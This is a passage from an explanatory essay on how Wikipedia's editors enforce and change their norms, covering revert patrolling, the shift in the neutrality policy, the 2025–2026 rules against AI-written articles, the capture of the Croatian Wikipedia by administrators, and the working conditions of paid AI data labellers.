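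A few editors can do a great deal of the enforcement. Schwitter found that about 95,000 registered editors had made at least one revert on the German Wikipedia by the end of 2019. Half of them had made no more than two, while one person had made 141,353. Editors who were administrators at some point made 37% of all reverts by registered editors. This kind of enforcement doesn't require many editors to be grateful to one another, though the heaviest patrollers may well value the esteem it brings.

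Bots reduce the effort further, since once someone has written the program, each additional revert takes almost no work. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), studied four periods in the first half of 2011 when the bot ClueBot NG was down, each lasting from days to weeks. The typical time before a bad edit was reverted nearly doubled, but other editors and tools eventually caught up. The outages were presumably unrelated to the number of vandals, so they make a fairly clean natural experiment. The results suggest that the bot mainly made enforcement faster, and that people were willing to do much of the work without it, though perhaps not for years.

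### What recognition rewards

Editors can reward each other only for work they notice. On Wikipedia, they can easily see how many edits someone has made, but they have to read the edits to judge their quality. In a page history, an hour spent checking a source can look the same as a minute spent copying the citation from somewhere else.

In *Public Good Superstars*, Hergueux, Algan and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of this in 730 editors, whom they recruited through a banner on Wikipedia in December 2011. The editors played a game in groups of four. Each had $10 and could put any part of it into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot became $1.60, which the four shared equally, so each of them got 40 cents for every dollar anyone put in. The editors also said how much they would put in for each average contribution the others might make, which showed how far their generosity depended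 on other people's. To measure how much the editors cared about their image, the researchers had raters assess the editors' personal Wikipedia pages. The researchers then followed everyone's editing until November 2020.

Casual editors who returned generosity contributed more, as did those who cared about their image, but the link with image was about ten times as strong. Among editors who had received "barnstars", awards that editors give each other, only concern for image predicted who contributed most. In both groups, editors who cared about their image did lower-quality work on average. Editors who wrote more and were more cooperative received more awards, but the number of awards was unrelated to the quality of their edits.

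Hergueux and colleagues think that people who want recognition put their effort where others will see it. The data fit this explanation, but people who care about their image might write less carefully whatever the community rewarded. Randomised trials of awards have found that recognition can still help keep volunteers. But the easily given rewards Coleman describes have a drawback for a norm like verifiability, because visible activity is the easiest thing to reward and checking a source properly is mostly invisible.

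### The cost to newcomers

Enforcement that takes little effort also makes it easy to punish people who meant well. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia reached 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues wanted to know whether the project was attracting worse newcomers or driving away good ones. They randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Experienced editors then judged each newcomer's first editing session, without seeing its date, to separate people who were at least trying to help from vandals and pranksters.

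The share of newcomers who were trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session tripled from 6% to 18%, and the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 26% to 12%. The researchers had the impression that most of the rejected edits came from misunderstanding the norms.

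Among well-meaning newcomers, those who had an edit reverted had about 39% lower odds of staying, after allowing for the year they joined and how much they had edited in that session. Reverts made with an automated tool seemed to lower the odds further, but the sample contained so few of them that the extra reduction could plausibly be anything from 3% to 99%. In a separate sample of 100,000 newcomers, the extra reduction was about 50%. That estimate is much more precise, but the sample includes vandals, whose departure doesn't hurt Wikipedia.

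The tools also changed what happened after a revert. A widely cited Wikipedia essay recommends a cycle of "bold, revert, discuss", in which an editor makes a change and, if someone reverts it, discusses it with them. When newcomers tried this, experienced editors who had reverted by hand replied in 56–67% of cases, depending on the year, while those who had used Huggle replied in 7%. By mid-2008, three-quarters of new editors got their first message through an automated tool. A prewritten warning gives a reason, but it's of limited use to someone who doesn't understand the reason and can't get anyone to explain it.

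Rejection probably accounts for only part of the decline. Over the years, even newcomers whom nobody reverted became less likely to stay, and some researchers think there was less left to write. The reverted newcomers may also have been less able or less committed to begin with. The category "trying to help" is too broad to rule this out.

Evidence from other sites makes it less likely that the pattern is unique to Wikipedia. *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill, 2018) repeated part of the analysis on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia. Newcomers to those wikis were also less likely to stay if their first contributions were rejected. Rejections were not random on Wikipedia or on these wikis, so part of the difference may come from who was rejected rather than from the rejection itself.

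## How do the norms change over time?

If most editors who leave after a rejection share an interpretation of the rules, that interpretation loses support, and a norm can change without anyone rewriting the policy or changing their mind. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, argues that this happened to neutrality on the English Wikipedia. By contrast, the edition's editors applied norms they already accepted to a new tool, AI, before they wrote the rule against AI-written articles.

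### From "some say" to "pseudoscience"

In Wikipedia's early years, most editors took neutrality to mean describing a dispute without taking a side. The article on homeopathy, a treatment that uses extremely diluted substances, presented the views of both advocates and critics. By 2020 the neutrality policy still had the same name, but the article's first line described homeopathy as "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine".

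Steinsson, a political scientist, examined whether other articles had changed in the same way. He chose 63 on subjects that people had publicly linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, in areas such as health, climate, abortion and history. He classified each article's lead, the opening section that most readers see, at the end of each year from 2001 to mid-2020. His five categories run from most to least favourable to a fringe view, one that few experts or reputable sources support. The last column gives an invented example of each.

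| Category | What the lead does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fringe normalization | Presents the view as legitimate, without criticism | Homeopathy treats illness with highly diluted remedies. |
| Teach the controversy | Reports a live dispute between two sides | Advocates say homeopathy works, and critics say it doesn't. |
| False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise but lets supporters rebut them | Some medical organisations reject homeopathy, but homeopaths cite studies in its favour. |
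| Identification of the fringe view | Stresses that critics are the overwhelming majority, but still gives supporters space | The scientific consensus is that homeopathy doesn't work, though homeopaths dispute this. |
| Proactive fringe-busting | States the critics' position as fact and explains what is wrong with the view | Homeopathy is a pseudoscience, and its remedies usually contain no active ingredient. |

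Older articles tended to start near the top of this scale and move down, while newer ones tended to start near the bottom. None of the 63 moved up, which may be partly because of how the subjects were chosen. An idea that experts once dismissed and later accepted would probably no longer have a fringe reputation, so it would be missing from the sample. The coding is good evidence that Wikipedia became harder on ideas that are still considered fringe, but it doesn't measure how well editors distinguish bad ideas from merely unpopular ones.

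### Why one side left

To explain the change, Steinsson read the archived arguments behind the 63 articles, along with noticeboard discussions and arbitration rulings. He sorted the editors into two camps. The "anti-fringe" camp wanted to rely on the strongest sources and state their conclusions as fact. The "pro-fringe" camp wanted to use a wider range of sources and attribute every contested claim to someone. On the homeopathy page, for example, this camp wanted to present sceptical studies as opinion and add rebuttals from homeopathic organisations. Steinsson applies the "pro-fringe" label to supporters of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, but also to editors sympathetic to conservatism.

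Both camps could appeal to the neutrality policy, because a duty to represent views fairly doesn't settle how to word a sentence about homeopathy. But the anti-fringe camp won important early disputes. Arbitration cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 led to sanctions for misconduct, mostly against prolific pro-fringe editors, and the rulings endorsed some anti-fringe views. Between 2005 and 2008, small groups of experienced editors, many of them anti-fringe, also wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources, which they could cite in later disputes.

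Each victory made the next one easier. The editors who stayed gained experience, which improved their chances of becoming administrators. They also outnumbered their opponents. Under the three-revert rule, four allies can together revert a page twelve times in a day, while a lone opponent can revert it only three times before risking a block.

Numbers matter even more in votes, because a change usually needs about two-thirds support. Suppose 100 editors vote on whether to bar a newspaper as a source, and the proposal fails with 60 in favour and 40 against. If ten opponents leave before the next vote and nobody changes their mind, it passes with 60 votes out of 90. It also passes if 14 opponents and 6 supporters leave, because 54 of the remaining 80 editors are in favour.

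Steinsson thinks something like this happened with the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. Earlier discussions had not produced enough support for banning such sources, but in 2017 editors voted to "deprecate" the paper, which means articles generally can't cite it for facts. Over the next four years they deprecated 38 more sources. Ranking sources this way also left articles with fewer disputes between sources to describe. If the *New York Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees, editors would once have attributed a view to each. Now that they have judged the *Post* unreliable, they can state the *Times*'s description as fact.

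Some editors on the losing side kept fighting until administrators banned them. Others left or edited less, including one with about 65,000 edits who complained of a liberal bias and blamed unequal treatment by administrators and the number of opponents on contested pages. Still others adapted. For example, a conservative editor might insist on stating a *New York Times* story as fact when the story criticised a left-leaning politician. This would help entrench the ranking of sources that other conservatives had opposed.

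The theory depends on which editors left, and part of the evidence for this is circular. Steinsson identified some members of the camps from lists of editors facing sanctions, who were already more likely than most to end up banned. But he also sampled contested votes on how neutrality applied to fringe topics and checked what later happened to the voters. This is a fairer test because it sorts people by their opinions. Those who had voted for the pro-fringe side disappeared at a higher rate. Many of the pro-fringe voters who disappeared had been prolific editors, while many of the anti-fringe voters who disappeared had not, so the pattern doesn't just reflect fringe topics attracting people who edit only briefly.

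### Could something else explain it?

Wikipedia articles should follow their sources, but changes in what newspapers and scientists said don't explain every change in the articles. On some subjects, scientific opinion was already lopsided when editors were still writing "some say". The sources also didn't all move in the same direction. Some opponents of mainstream climate science stopped denying that the planet had warmed and began to dispute how far humans were responsible, and editors excluded or rebutted those arguments too. Changes in the sources may explain more about subjects such as sexuality, where mainstream coverage has moved a long way.

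Outside events may also explain the change. The Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's election and the spread of fake news websites all came shortly before the *Daily Mail* vote. But the articles had been changing for years by then, editors had been arguing about the reliability of sources for nearly a decade, and the *Daily Mail* is a long-established newspaper. The events of 2016 may still have affected the timing of the ban. Departures better explain why opponents could no longer block it than why it came in 2017.

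Steinsson considers it unlikely that newcomers with different opinions outvoted the earlier editors, because experienced editors have such an advantage in disputes. Many of the earliest editors on pseudoscience pages also said they were scientists or had advanced degrees, so later arrivals probably weren't much friendlier to mainstream science.

Persuasion is harder to rule out. Many members of both camps voted the same way for years, which suggests that few of them changed sides. But many new people joined over nearly two decades and had to learn what neutrality meant. In Steinsson's account, experienced editors taught them the accepted interpretation and drove out those who resisted. Departures can explain why newcomers met only one interpretation, but explaining why they accepted it requires either persuasion or the self-selection that Sanger describes.

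If Steinsson is right, articles should drift the other way when the other camp wins early. None of the 63 articles is such a case, though he points out that the Croatian Wikipedia, which has the same core rules, came to lend credence to pseudohistory.

### Did Wikipedia lose its neutrality?

Larry Sanger thinks Wikipedia's neutrality policy has changed. He says that he and Jimmy Wales meant articles to include a broad range of views and to describe controversies without taking sides. On this view, an article that calls homeopathy pseudoscience without attributing that judgment to anyone takes a side, even if the judgment is correct. In his *Nine Theses*, Sanger calls on Wikipedia to revive the original neutrality policy, abolish its blacklists of sources and allow competing articles on the same subject. He recalls turning down a similar plan for competing articles in the project's early days.

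Steinsson's history supports Sanger's claim that the meaning of neutrality changed, but not necessarily that it changed for the worse. The usual reply to that second claim is that giving two views similar space misleads readers when nearly all the evidence favours one of them. This argument predates most of the departures. In September 2003 Wales told the project's mailing list that a view held by an extremely small minority didn't belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article. In 2006 he described neutrality as a term of art and said that "a community fills it with meaning over time".

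The reply is strongest on questions that evidence can settle, such as whether a homeopathic remedy works better than a placebo. It is weaker on questions that no trial can settle, such as whether a politician deserves a contested label. On political subjects, a community that has lost many of its conservative editors has fewer people who would notice a slant, so agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that an article is fair. The process Steinsson describes favours whichever camp wins early, whether or not that camp is right.

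### Applying old norms to AI text

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone could produce a plausible encyclopedia article in seconds. In December 2023, editors on Wikipedia's Discord chat server noticed that several strange articles used the same stock phrases, such as "stands as a testament". They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers look for AI-written text that breaks Wikipedia's rules and repair or remove it. Co-founder Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI, gave this account to *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) summarises the interview, but an AI wrote the summary and nobody read it before publication. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* has a similar account from a founding member.

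Editors keep a public list called "Signs of AI writing". The early signs were mostly phrases and needless concluding sections. By 2025 they were more structural, such as grouping things in threes, and meant little unless several appeared together. The list also describes how models exaggerate the importance of their subjects, for example by calling the inventor of a train-coupling device "a revolutionary titan of industry". Volunteers also look at behaviour, since someone who posts five articles of several thousand words within five minutes probably didn't write them. The list is advice, not policy, because people sometimes write this way themselves.

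False citations are harder to spot than bad style. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French works, so a reader would have had to open them to notice that neither was relevant and that the French one was about a different creature.

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. Wikipedia had no settled norms about such use at the time, but the editors judged the models by its existing core policies. Promotional phrases such as "one of the best" violated neutrality, and made-up references violated verifiability. Zhou and colleagues class made-up facts as original research, since no reliable source has published them. Before using a model's text, the editors checked whether it made sense, compared it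 with sources and rewrote it, often heavily.

Other people also enforced a standard. An editor with only about ten edits posted a draft and was immediately told that it looked AI-generated and "we don't want that kind of material". Experienced editors usually had no such trouble, and one received high praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done. This suggests that people mainly objected to bad text, which experienced editors knew how to fix. But one interviewee had seen others severely criticise an article for being AI-generated, and another was furious at a false accusation. For some editors, then, the origin of a text mattered as well as its quality.

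The sample is small and includes only people who had used AI, so we can't use it to estimate how common these attitudes were. But it shows that newcomers could face disapproval for AI-written text before there was a general rule against it.

### Writing the rule

Editors introduced the written rules piecemeal. In 2025 they agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references that didn't exist. One supporter, quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, said that reviewers were "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". A high score from an AI detector isn't enough to justify such a deletion, because detectors make mistakes. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a 2025 review, the English edition also prohibited using AI to create images or take part in talk-page discussions.

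A very short guideline followed on 24 November 2025. It stated that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). The summary at the top of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models read "Don't do it." The guideline did not cover AI-written additions to existing articles, and a discussion of broader rules in late 2025 was inconclusive.

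In March 2026 editors adopted a stricter version by 44 votes to 2. It prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". The interviewed editors had already been applying these policies on their own.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the ban's two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content. Caution is needed even then, because a model can change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition. Wikipedia requires inline citations for claims that someone is likely to challenge. It also tells translators to tag raw machine output as needing review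 by a person skilled in both languages. Wikipedia's page on large language models calls the policy a "near-blanket ban" and says the permitted uses hardly count as exceptions.

The translation exception is hard to police. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes OKA, an organisation that paid contractors, mostly in poorer countries, to translate articles with chatbots. Their written instructions were not to change the content unless they had checked that the chatbot was correct. Errors still reached Wikipedia, so the instructions were evidently not enough.

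The boundary of the copyediting exception is also unclear. One version of the guideline allows a model to suggest "basic copyedits", while another allows "refinements". Editors could disagree about when refining a paragraph becomes rewriting it, much as they disagreed about what neutrality required. They also have to decide who has broken the rule. Under the guideline, editors should not rely on style alone, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports, and should consider the author's recent edits and whether the text complies with the core policies.

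The German edition had adopted its own ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor. That ban also permits machine translation and the use of AI to find errors or do research. The Ukrainian edition adopted a rule later. The English vote was far more one-sided than the German one, but only 46 people took part, so it is weak evidence of how the English edition's other editors felt.

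### Has the rule reduced AI text?

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff gave an early estimate of how much AI text there was. They set two AI detectors to each flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality and often promoted their authors or one side of a controversy.

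If detectors flag a smaller share of new articles and drafts after March 2026, the guideline may not be the reason. The speedy-deletion rule and the first guideline were already in force, so a decline could have begun before the vote. Newer models may leave fewer signs for detectors to find, and people who know about the ban have a motive to disguise their use of AI. Reviewers might also be deleting bad drafts faster, which would lower the share among the surviving pages even if people were submitting just as many.

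Comparing language editions would be more informative because they adopted their rules at different times. If the share fell in each edition soon after its rule took effect, but not in editions without a rule, it would be much harder to attribute the decline to better models or better disguises.

### Departures and extensions

The cleanup project began a little over two years before the March 2026 vote, whereas the neutrality norm took well over a decade to change. Editors could move faster on AI because they already agreed that made-up references were unacceptable, and only had to agree that AI text was too likely to contain them. But a rule justified this way could lose support as models improve. In June 2026 Wales said that newer models made things up less often but the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). If models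 became as reliable as careful editors, people who dislike AI text for its own sake would need a different argument for the ban.

Departures may also have contributed to the AI rule. Newcomers who relied on chatbots were already facing rejection before the vote, and any who quit weren't there to oppose it. The lopsided result might therefore partly reflect who was left, though nobody seems to have traced the voters as Steinsson did for neutrality.

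Similar departures could change what a norm means among labellers. Suppose a company asks them to choose the less biased of two answers and gives less work to those who often disagree with its reviewers. Agreement will rise as the dissenters leave, even if nobody's judgment improves, and the reward model will learn the remaining labellers' idea of bias.

Labellers can extend a norm to new situations only if they already have one. Companies can dismiss labellers for letting AI do their work, but labellers who already expected each other to check claims would have reason to distrust a chatbot's answer before the company made a rule against using it. Without that expectation, they would depend on the company to foresee and forbid each new shortcut.

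## Do the same rules work in other communities?

A company that wanted its labellers to check claims could start by copying Wikipedia's rules. That makes sense only if the rules help explain why Wikipedia's editors behave as they do, and the history of one successful encyclopedia isn't enough to show that.

In *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, Hill and Shaw (2020) claim that Wikipedia is that laboratory, and some of the studies they describe are true experiments. In one, researchers improved a random set of articles about small European cities, and tourism to those cities rose compared with cities whose articles they had left alone. Because the cities were chosen at random, the better articles probably caused the difference. But this experiment tests how Wikipedia affects the world, not how its rules affect editors.

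No natural experiment exists for Wikipedia's rules. In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control assign the treatment almost at random. The weeks when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG was down roughly fit that description, but nobody randomly assigned the neutrality policy to some encyclopedias and not others. Editors also chose to join, and people who hated the rules could leave.

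Another difficulty is that researchers study Wikipedia largely because it succeeded. If 100 new encyclopedias were started, half with a neutrality rule and half without, and two in each half succeeded, the rule would have made no difference to success. But a researcher who looked only at one of the successes with the rule would find a neutral, thriving encyclopedia and might well credit the rule. To find the mistake, the researcher would also have to count the 48 encyclopedias that had the rule and failed.

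Hill and Shaw admit that they still know little about when findings about Wikipedia's organisation will apply elsewhere. They also tried the reverse, testing on Wikipedia a method of helping newcomers settle in that had long worked in traditional organisations, but it seemed to have little effect on how many stayed.

### The encyclopedias that stayed small

*Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2011) compares Wikipedia with seven other attempts at a collaborative online encyclopedia in English. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, lists them in its report of Hill's talk. The earliest, Interpedia, began in late 1993 and was over by mid-1994. Two others, Everything2 and h2g2, were still running in 2011. Several of the seven built lasting communities, but none came near Wikipedia's size.

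Hill interviewed the people who had started the projects and read about 3,000 pages of archives. One of his explanations for Wikipedia's success is that people already knew what an encyclopedia article looked like, so they could start writing one without much instruction. Copyright Evidence's *Hill (2013)*, a summary of the finished paper, gives another, which is that Wikipedia gave contributors little personal credit for the text or ownership of it. That probably helped the norms as well as recruitment, because an article is easier to correct when rewriting it doesn't slight a named author.

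Neither explanation involves a rule about honesty or fairness. Nupedia is the most useful of the seven projects for judging the rules, because it had the same founders, neutrality rule and ban on original research as Wikipedia but put every article through expert review. It completed very few articles in its first year. The rules were clearly not enough to attract volunteers, though they may have helped volunteers work together once they came.

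Only one of the eight projects was a great success, so almost any feature unique to Wikipedia could explain it. The projects shared a language and roughly a goal but started at different times, and far fewer people were online in 1993 than in 2001. Hill also drew his explanations from the cases after he knew how they had turned out. He was explaining how many people contributed, so a small encyclopedia with careful writers would count as a failure.

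### Five editions with a common core

Wikipedia's own language editions are a closer comparison. They run on the same software, pursue the same goal and share a few founding principles, but each community writes and enforces its own rules. Hwang and Shaw matched rules across the five largest editions (English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish) using the links between pages on the same subject in different languages.

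Of the 780 rule pages in the five editions, 221 had a counterpart in all four of the others and 259 had none. The 221 pages include each shared rule once per edition, so only about 44 distinct rules are common to all five. They make up about 14% of the English edition's 313 rule pages and 42% of the Spanish edition's 105. Shared rules tend to be older, with a median creation date of 2004, compared with 2007 for rules found in only one edition. A typical shared rule also has about 70 times as many pages linking to it. Over the years, each edition's rules became more distinctive, mostly because editors added local rules to the shared ones.

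The five communities didn't arrive at these 44 rules separately, so the overlap doesn't show that an encyclopedia needs them. The Japanese edition created 29 rules, a quarter of its total, in its first year, and at least 16 of them began as translations of English pages. Hwang and Shaw also point out that many of the shared rules are practically obligatory, because they express principles that every Wikipedia has to accept.

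The comparison is more informative about differences between the editions' rules than about similarities. The software and the goal are nearly the same everywhere, so they can't explain why the rules drifted apart, but each community's size, members and history might. Some of the drift may not be real, because a rule looks unique if nobody has linked it to its counterpart in another edition. A link also shows only that two pages cover the same subject. Two editions can both have a neutrality policy but mean very different things by it, as happened with the Croatian Wikipedia.

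### The capture of the Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right accounts of history. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) gives the example of Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime killed prisoners during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian article also gave Holocaust deniers' death tolls the same weight as historians', which a reader might have mistaken for neutrality.

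Kharazian and colleagues interviewed people who described how the group took over. Between 2005 and 2007 the edition's founders became much less active, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, the new leader was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint or remove administrators. Another prominent administrator got friends into important posts. Two of these friends became "checkusers", who can see technical data that shows whether one person is running several accounts, and one of them later faked such data to clear the administrator. The group settled matters in private chats and then presented its decisions on the wiki as if everyone agreed.

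The Croatian edition's administrators didn't need to repeal any rules, because they could use the existing ones for their own purposes. One of them cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Another editor's contributions on gay and transgender subjects were repeatedly removed, supposedly for faults in language or style. A newcomer who tried to learn the norms by watching who got blocked would have learned not to criticise the administrators.

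Removing the group took a long time, even though much of this was public. Editors began complaining in about 2007, according to Smallbones (2021) in *Croatian Wikipedia*. In 2013 a Facebook page started exposing some of the worst articles, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. Other editors then tried several times to regain control, but failed. The group finally fell because of evidence that an administrator, Kubura, had used fake accounts to sway discussions and elections. In November 2020, after a discussion among editors from across the Wikimedia projects, he received a global ban, which applies to every edition. Other administrators lost their posts. Kharazian and colleagues give most of the credit to volunteers. Jan Eissfeldt, the Wikimedia Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation hadn't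 adequately understood some of the risks.

### Why there and not next door?

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand each other. Each language has its own Wikipedia, and there is also a combined Serbo-Croatian edition. All four editions have the same core policies and software. Kharazian and colleagues compared them to find out why only one had been taken over. The figures for editors and reading devices are monthly averages since 2016.

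| Edition | Started | Articles | Active editors | Reading devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbo-Croatian | January 2002 | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | December 2002 | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Croatian | February 2003 | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbian | February 2003 | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |

They propose that three conditions together made the capture possible. The first is that the edition was worth capturing. The Croatian and Serbian editions both had many readers and a community that cared a great deal about national history. The other two had fewer readers, and nationalists had little to gain from the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one interviewee called a place for "outcasts".

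The second condition is that outsiders couldn't easily get into positions of power. A founder of the Serbian Wikipedia recalled that in its early days, anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. As a result, no faction held all the posts. Another editor put the split between liberals and right-wingers at about 50–50. On the Croatian Wikipedia, people gained these positions by getting on with the existing administrators.

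The third is that the Croatian edition relied on personal trust where others had procedures. Even in June 2021, its page about administrators contained no process for removing one, and the edition had never adopted a policy on blocking. The Serbian edition had both. It also required voters in administrator elections to have an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which made it harder to win with fake accounts. Wikimedia Serbia, a registered non-profit, also brought outside attention, although it didn't control the articles.

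This explanation is plausible, but comparing two editions can't show whether the second condition, the third, or some other difference between Croatia and Serbia was responsible. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, so the Serbian edition had more potential editors. Some of the supposed causes may also be effects. A group that wants to stay in power has good reason not to write a rule for removing administrators, and some of the shortage of editors came from people leaving because of the hostility. The closed circle at the top is more likely to be a cause, since interviewees said it had formed before 2011.

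Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, nearly all in English, and the evidence is mostly what those people remembered. The researchers acknowledge that most interviewees already saw capture as a threat, and that two former Croatian administrators who were said to have played key roles never replied. The account of the Serbian edition's open beginnings comes from one of its founders.

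More recent events have made the Serbian edition a less reassuring example. On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation globally banned six of its administrators and most active editors after reports of political bias (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*). The bans don't prove that a group had captured the edition, as one had in Croatia. But Kharazian and colleagues, whose model put Serbian Wikipedia at low risk, may have been comparing a captured edition with one whose problems were less advanced or less visible. Openness and procedures may still reduce the risk of capture, but the case for this is weaker than it looked in 2024.

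Other editions have had similar trouble. Editors of the Azerbaijani Wikipedia complained about abusive blocks, fake accounts, decisions made in private chat groups, and distorted articles on the Armenian genocide. Their complaint led to the removal of one administrator in 2019. Kharazian and colleagues also mention reports of similar arrangements on the Hindi, Chechen and Japanese editions. The Japanese edition is especially relevant because its editors had translated many of the English rules in their first year.

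On the Chinese-language edition, the pressure may have come partly from outside. In September 2021 the Foundation locked seven users out of all its projects, removed the administrator rights of 12 and warned another 12, as The Signpost reported. *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021) reports that the Foundation was worried about infiltration and warned that outsiders might extort or persecute identifiable editors who had access to personal information. Election rules, such as a ban on voting twice, do little to protect an administrator from a visit by the police.

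### Do early leaders always entrench themselves?

A few people can hold on to power without nationalist politics. Shaw and Hill tested Michels's "iron law" of oligarchy on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010. They reasoned that if the law applied, a wiki would become less likely to appoint new administrators as it grew. Its existing administrators would also do more of the administrative work and undo more of what experienced members contributed.

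All three predictions held on average. Each time the number of registered contributors grew by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week fell by 19%. At that rate, a wiki that grew tenfold would have odds about 38% lower, even though it had ten times as many people to choose from. A 1% increase in accounts went with about 3% more administrative edits by administrators and 5% more reverts of experienced members' work. Shaw and Hill adjusted the first figure for the total amount of administrative editing and the second for how much the experienced members were editing.

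These wikis had the same software and host, and anyone could open an account on any of them. They differed in subject, founders and whatever rules they had written, so the results suggest that leaders tend to entrench themselves across a wide range of communities. But the sample consists of large wikis, so it again covers communities that survived, and the measures don't show whether the administrators were doing a bad job. A wiki with five capable administrators may not need a sixth, and some of the reverts may have been correct, because even experienced members make mistakes.

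An entrenched group can protect good norms as effectively as bad ones. The English edition's early, unusually persistent editors did much to establish the verifiability policy. But if such a group goes wrong, few people can stop it. Shaw and Hill note that some of the wikis stayed noticeably more democratic than others, so entrenchment is only a tendency. They couldn't say what those wikis had done differently.

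### What a new community can copy

Written rules are easy to copy from one community to another. Nupedia had two of Wikipedia's core policies before Wikipedia existed, the Japanese edition translated many of its rules within a year, and the Croatian edition had the same principles as the others throughout its capture. But a community can't simply import people who are able to contest how those in charge apply the rules.

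The Wikimedia Foundation commissioned an outside expert to report on the Croatian case, and most of the remedies in the 2021 report concern the community of editors. The expert argued that separate national editions had let editors sort themselves by political outlook, so each edition lost the variety of opinion that normally keeps articles balanced. The report recommended that the Croatian community rebuild its local governance, choose its administrators jointly with the neighbouring communities and consider merging back into the Serbo-Croatian edition, none of which would change the neutrality policy.

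Procedures still matter, because people who object to an administrator need a way to remove them, but somebody has to write those procedures. By July 2022 the Croatian edition had basic rules on administrators' conduct, but its policy on blocking was still a proposal that October. One of the new administrators said that fighting vandalism took up much of the time that could have gone into developing rules.

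The people must also disagree with each other to some extent. Hill and Shaw cite research which found that articles on contentious subjects tended to improve more when their editors were more politically divided. If so, an edition can lose part of its protection without any plot, because one side tires of losing and leaves. This seems to have happened in the English edition's disputes over neutrality.

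Even a divided and energetic community may need someone outside it to appeal to. Croatian Wikipedia editors knew for years what was wrong and could show it from the public record, but locally they had to complain to the same people they were complaining about. A company could easily add Wikipedia's verifiability policy to its labelling handbook. But if labellers couldn't see how their supervisors applied it, or take a complaint about a supervisor to someone else, they would be in much the same position as the Croatian editors.

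## Under what rules do paid AI data labellers work?

Many labellers never deal with the company whose model they help to train. An AI company such as OpenAI or Meta buys labels from a data firm, which hires the labellers, usually as independent contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these firms. When the *Guardian* reported in September 2025 on the people who rate the answers of Google's AI, Google replied that its suppliers employed them. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's description of these raters as a middle layer. They earn more than labellers in Nairobi or Bogotá and far less than the engineers who design the models.

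A labeller who thinks an instruction is wrong can usually raise it only with the data firm, which may know little more than the labeller does. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge. A senior employee of one data firm told him that the AI companies withhold information from the firms, so the firms "inevitably" withhold it from the labellers.

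### Hiring, pay and secrecy

Mercor is the best documented of these firms. According to Fortune (2026), applicants fill in a form and answer an AI interviewer's questions about their field, and staff then review the result. Mercor told the magazine that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. The contractors have no set hours. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

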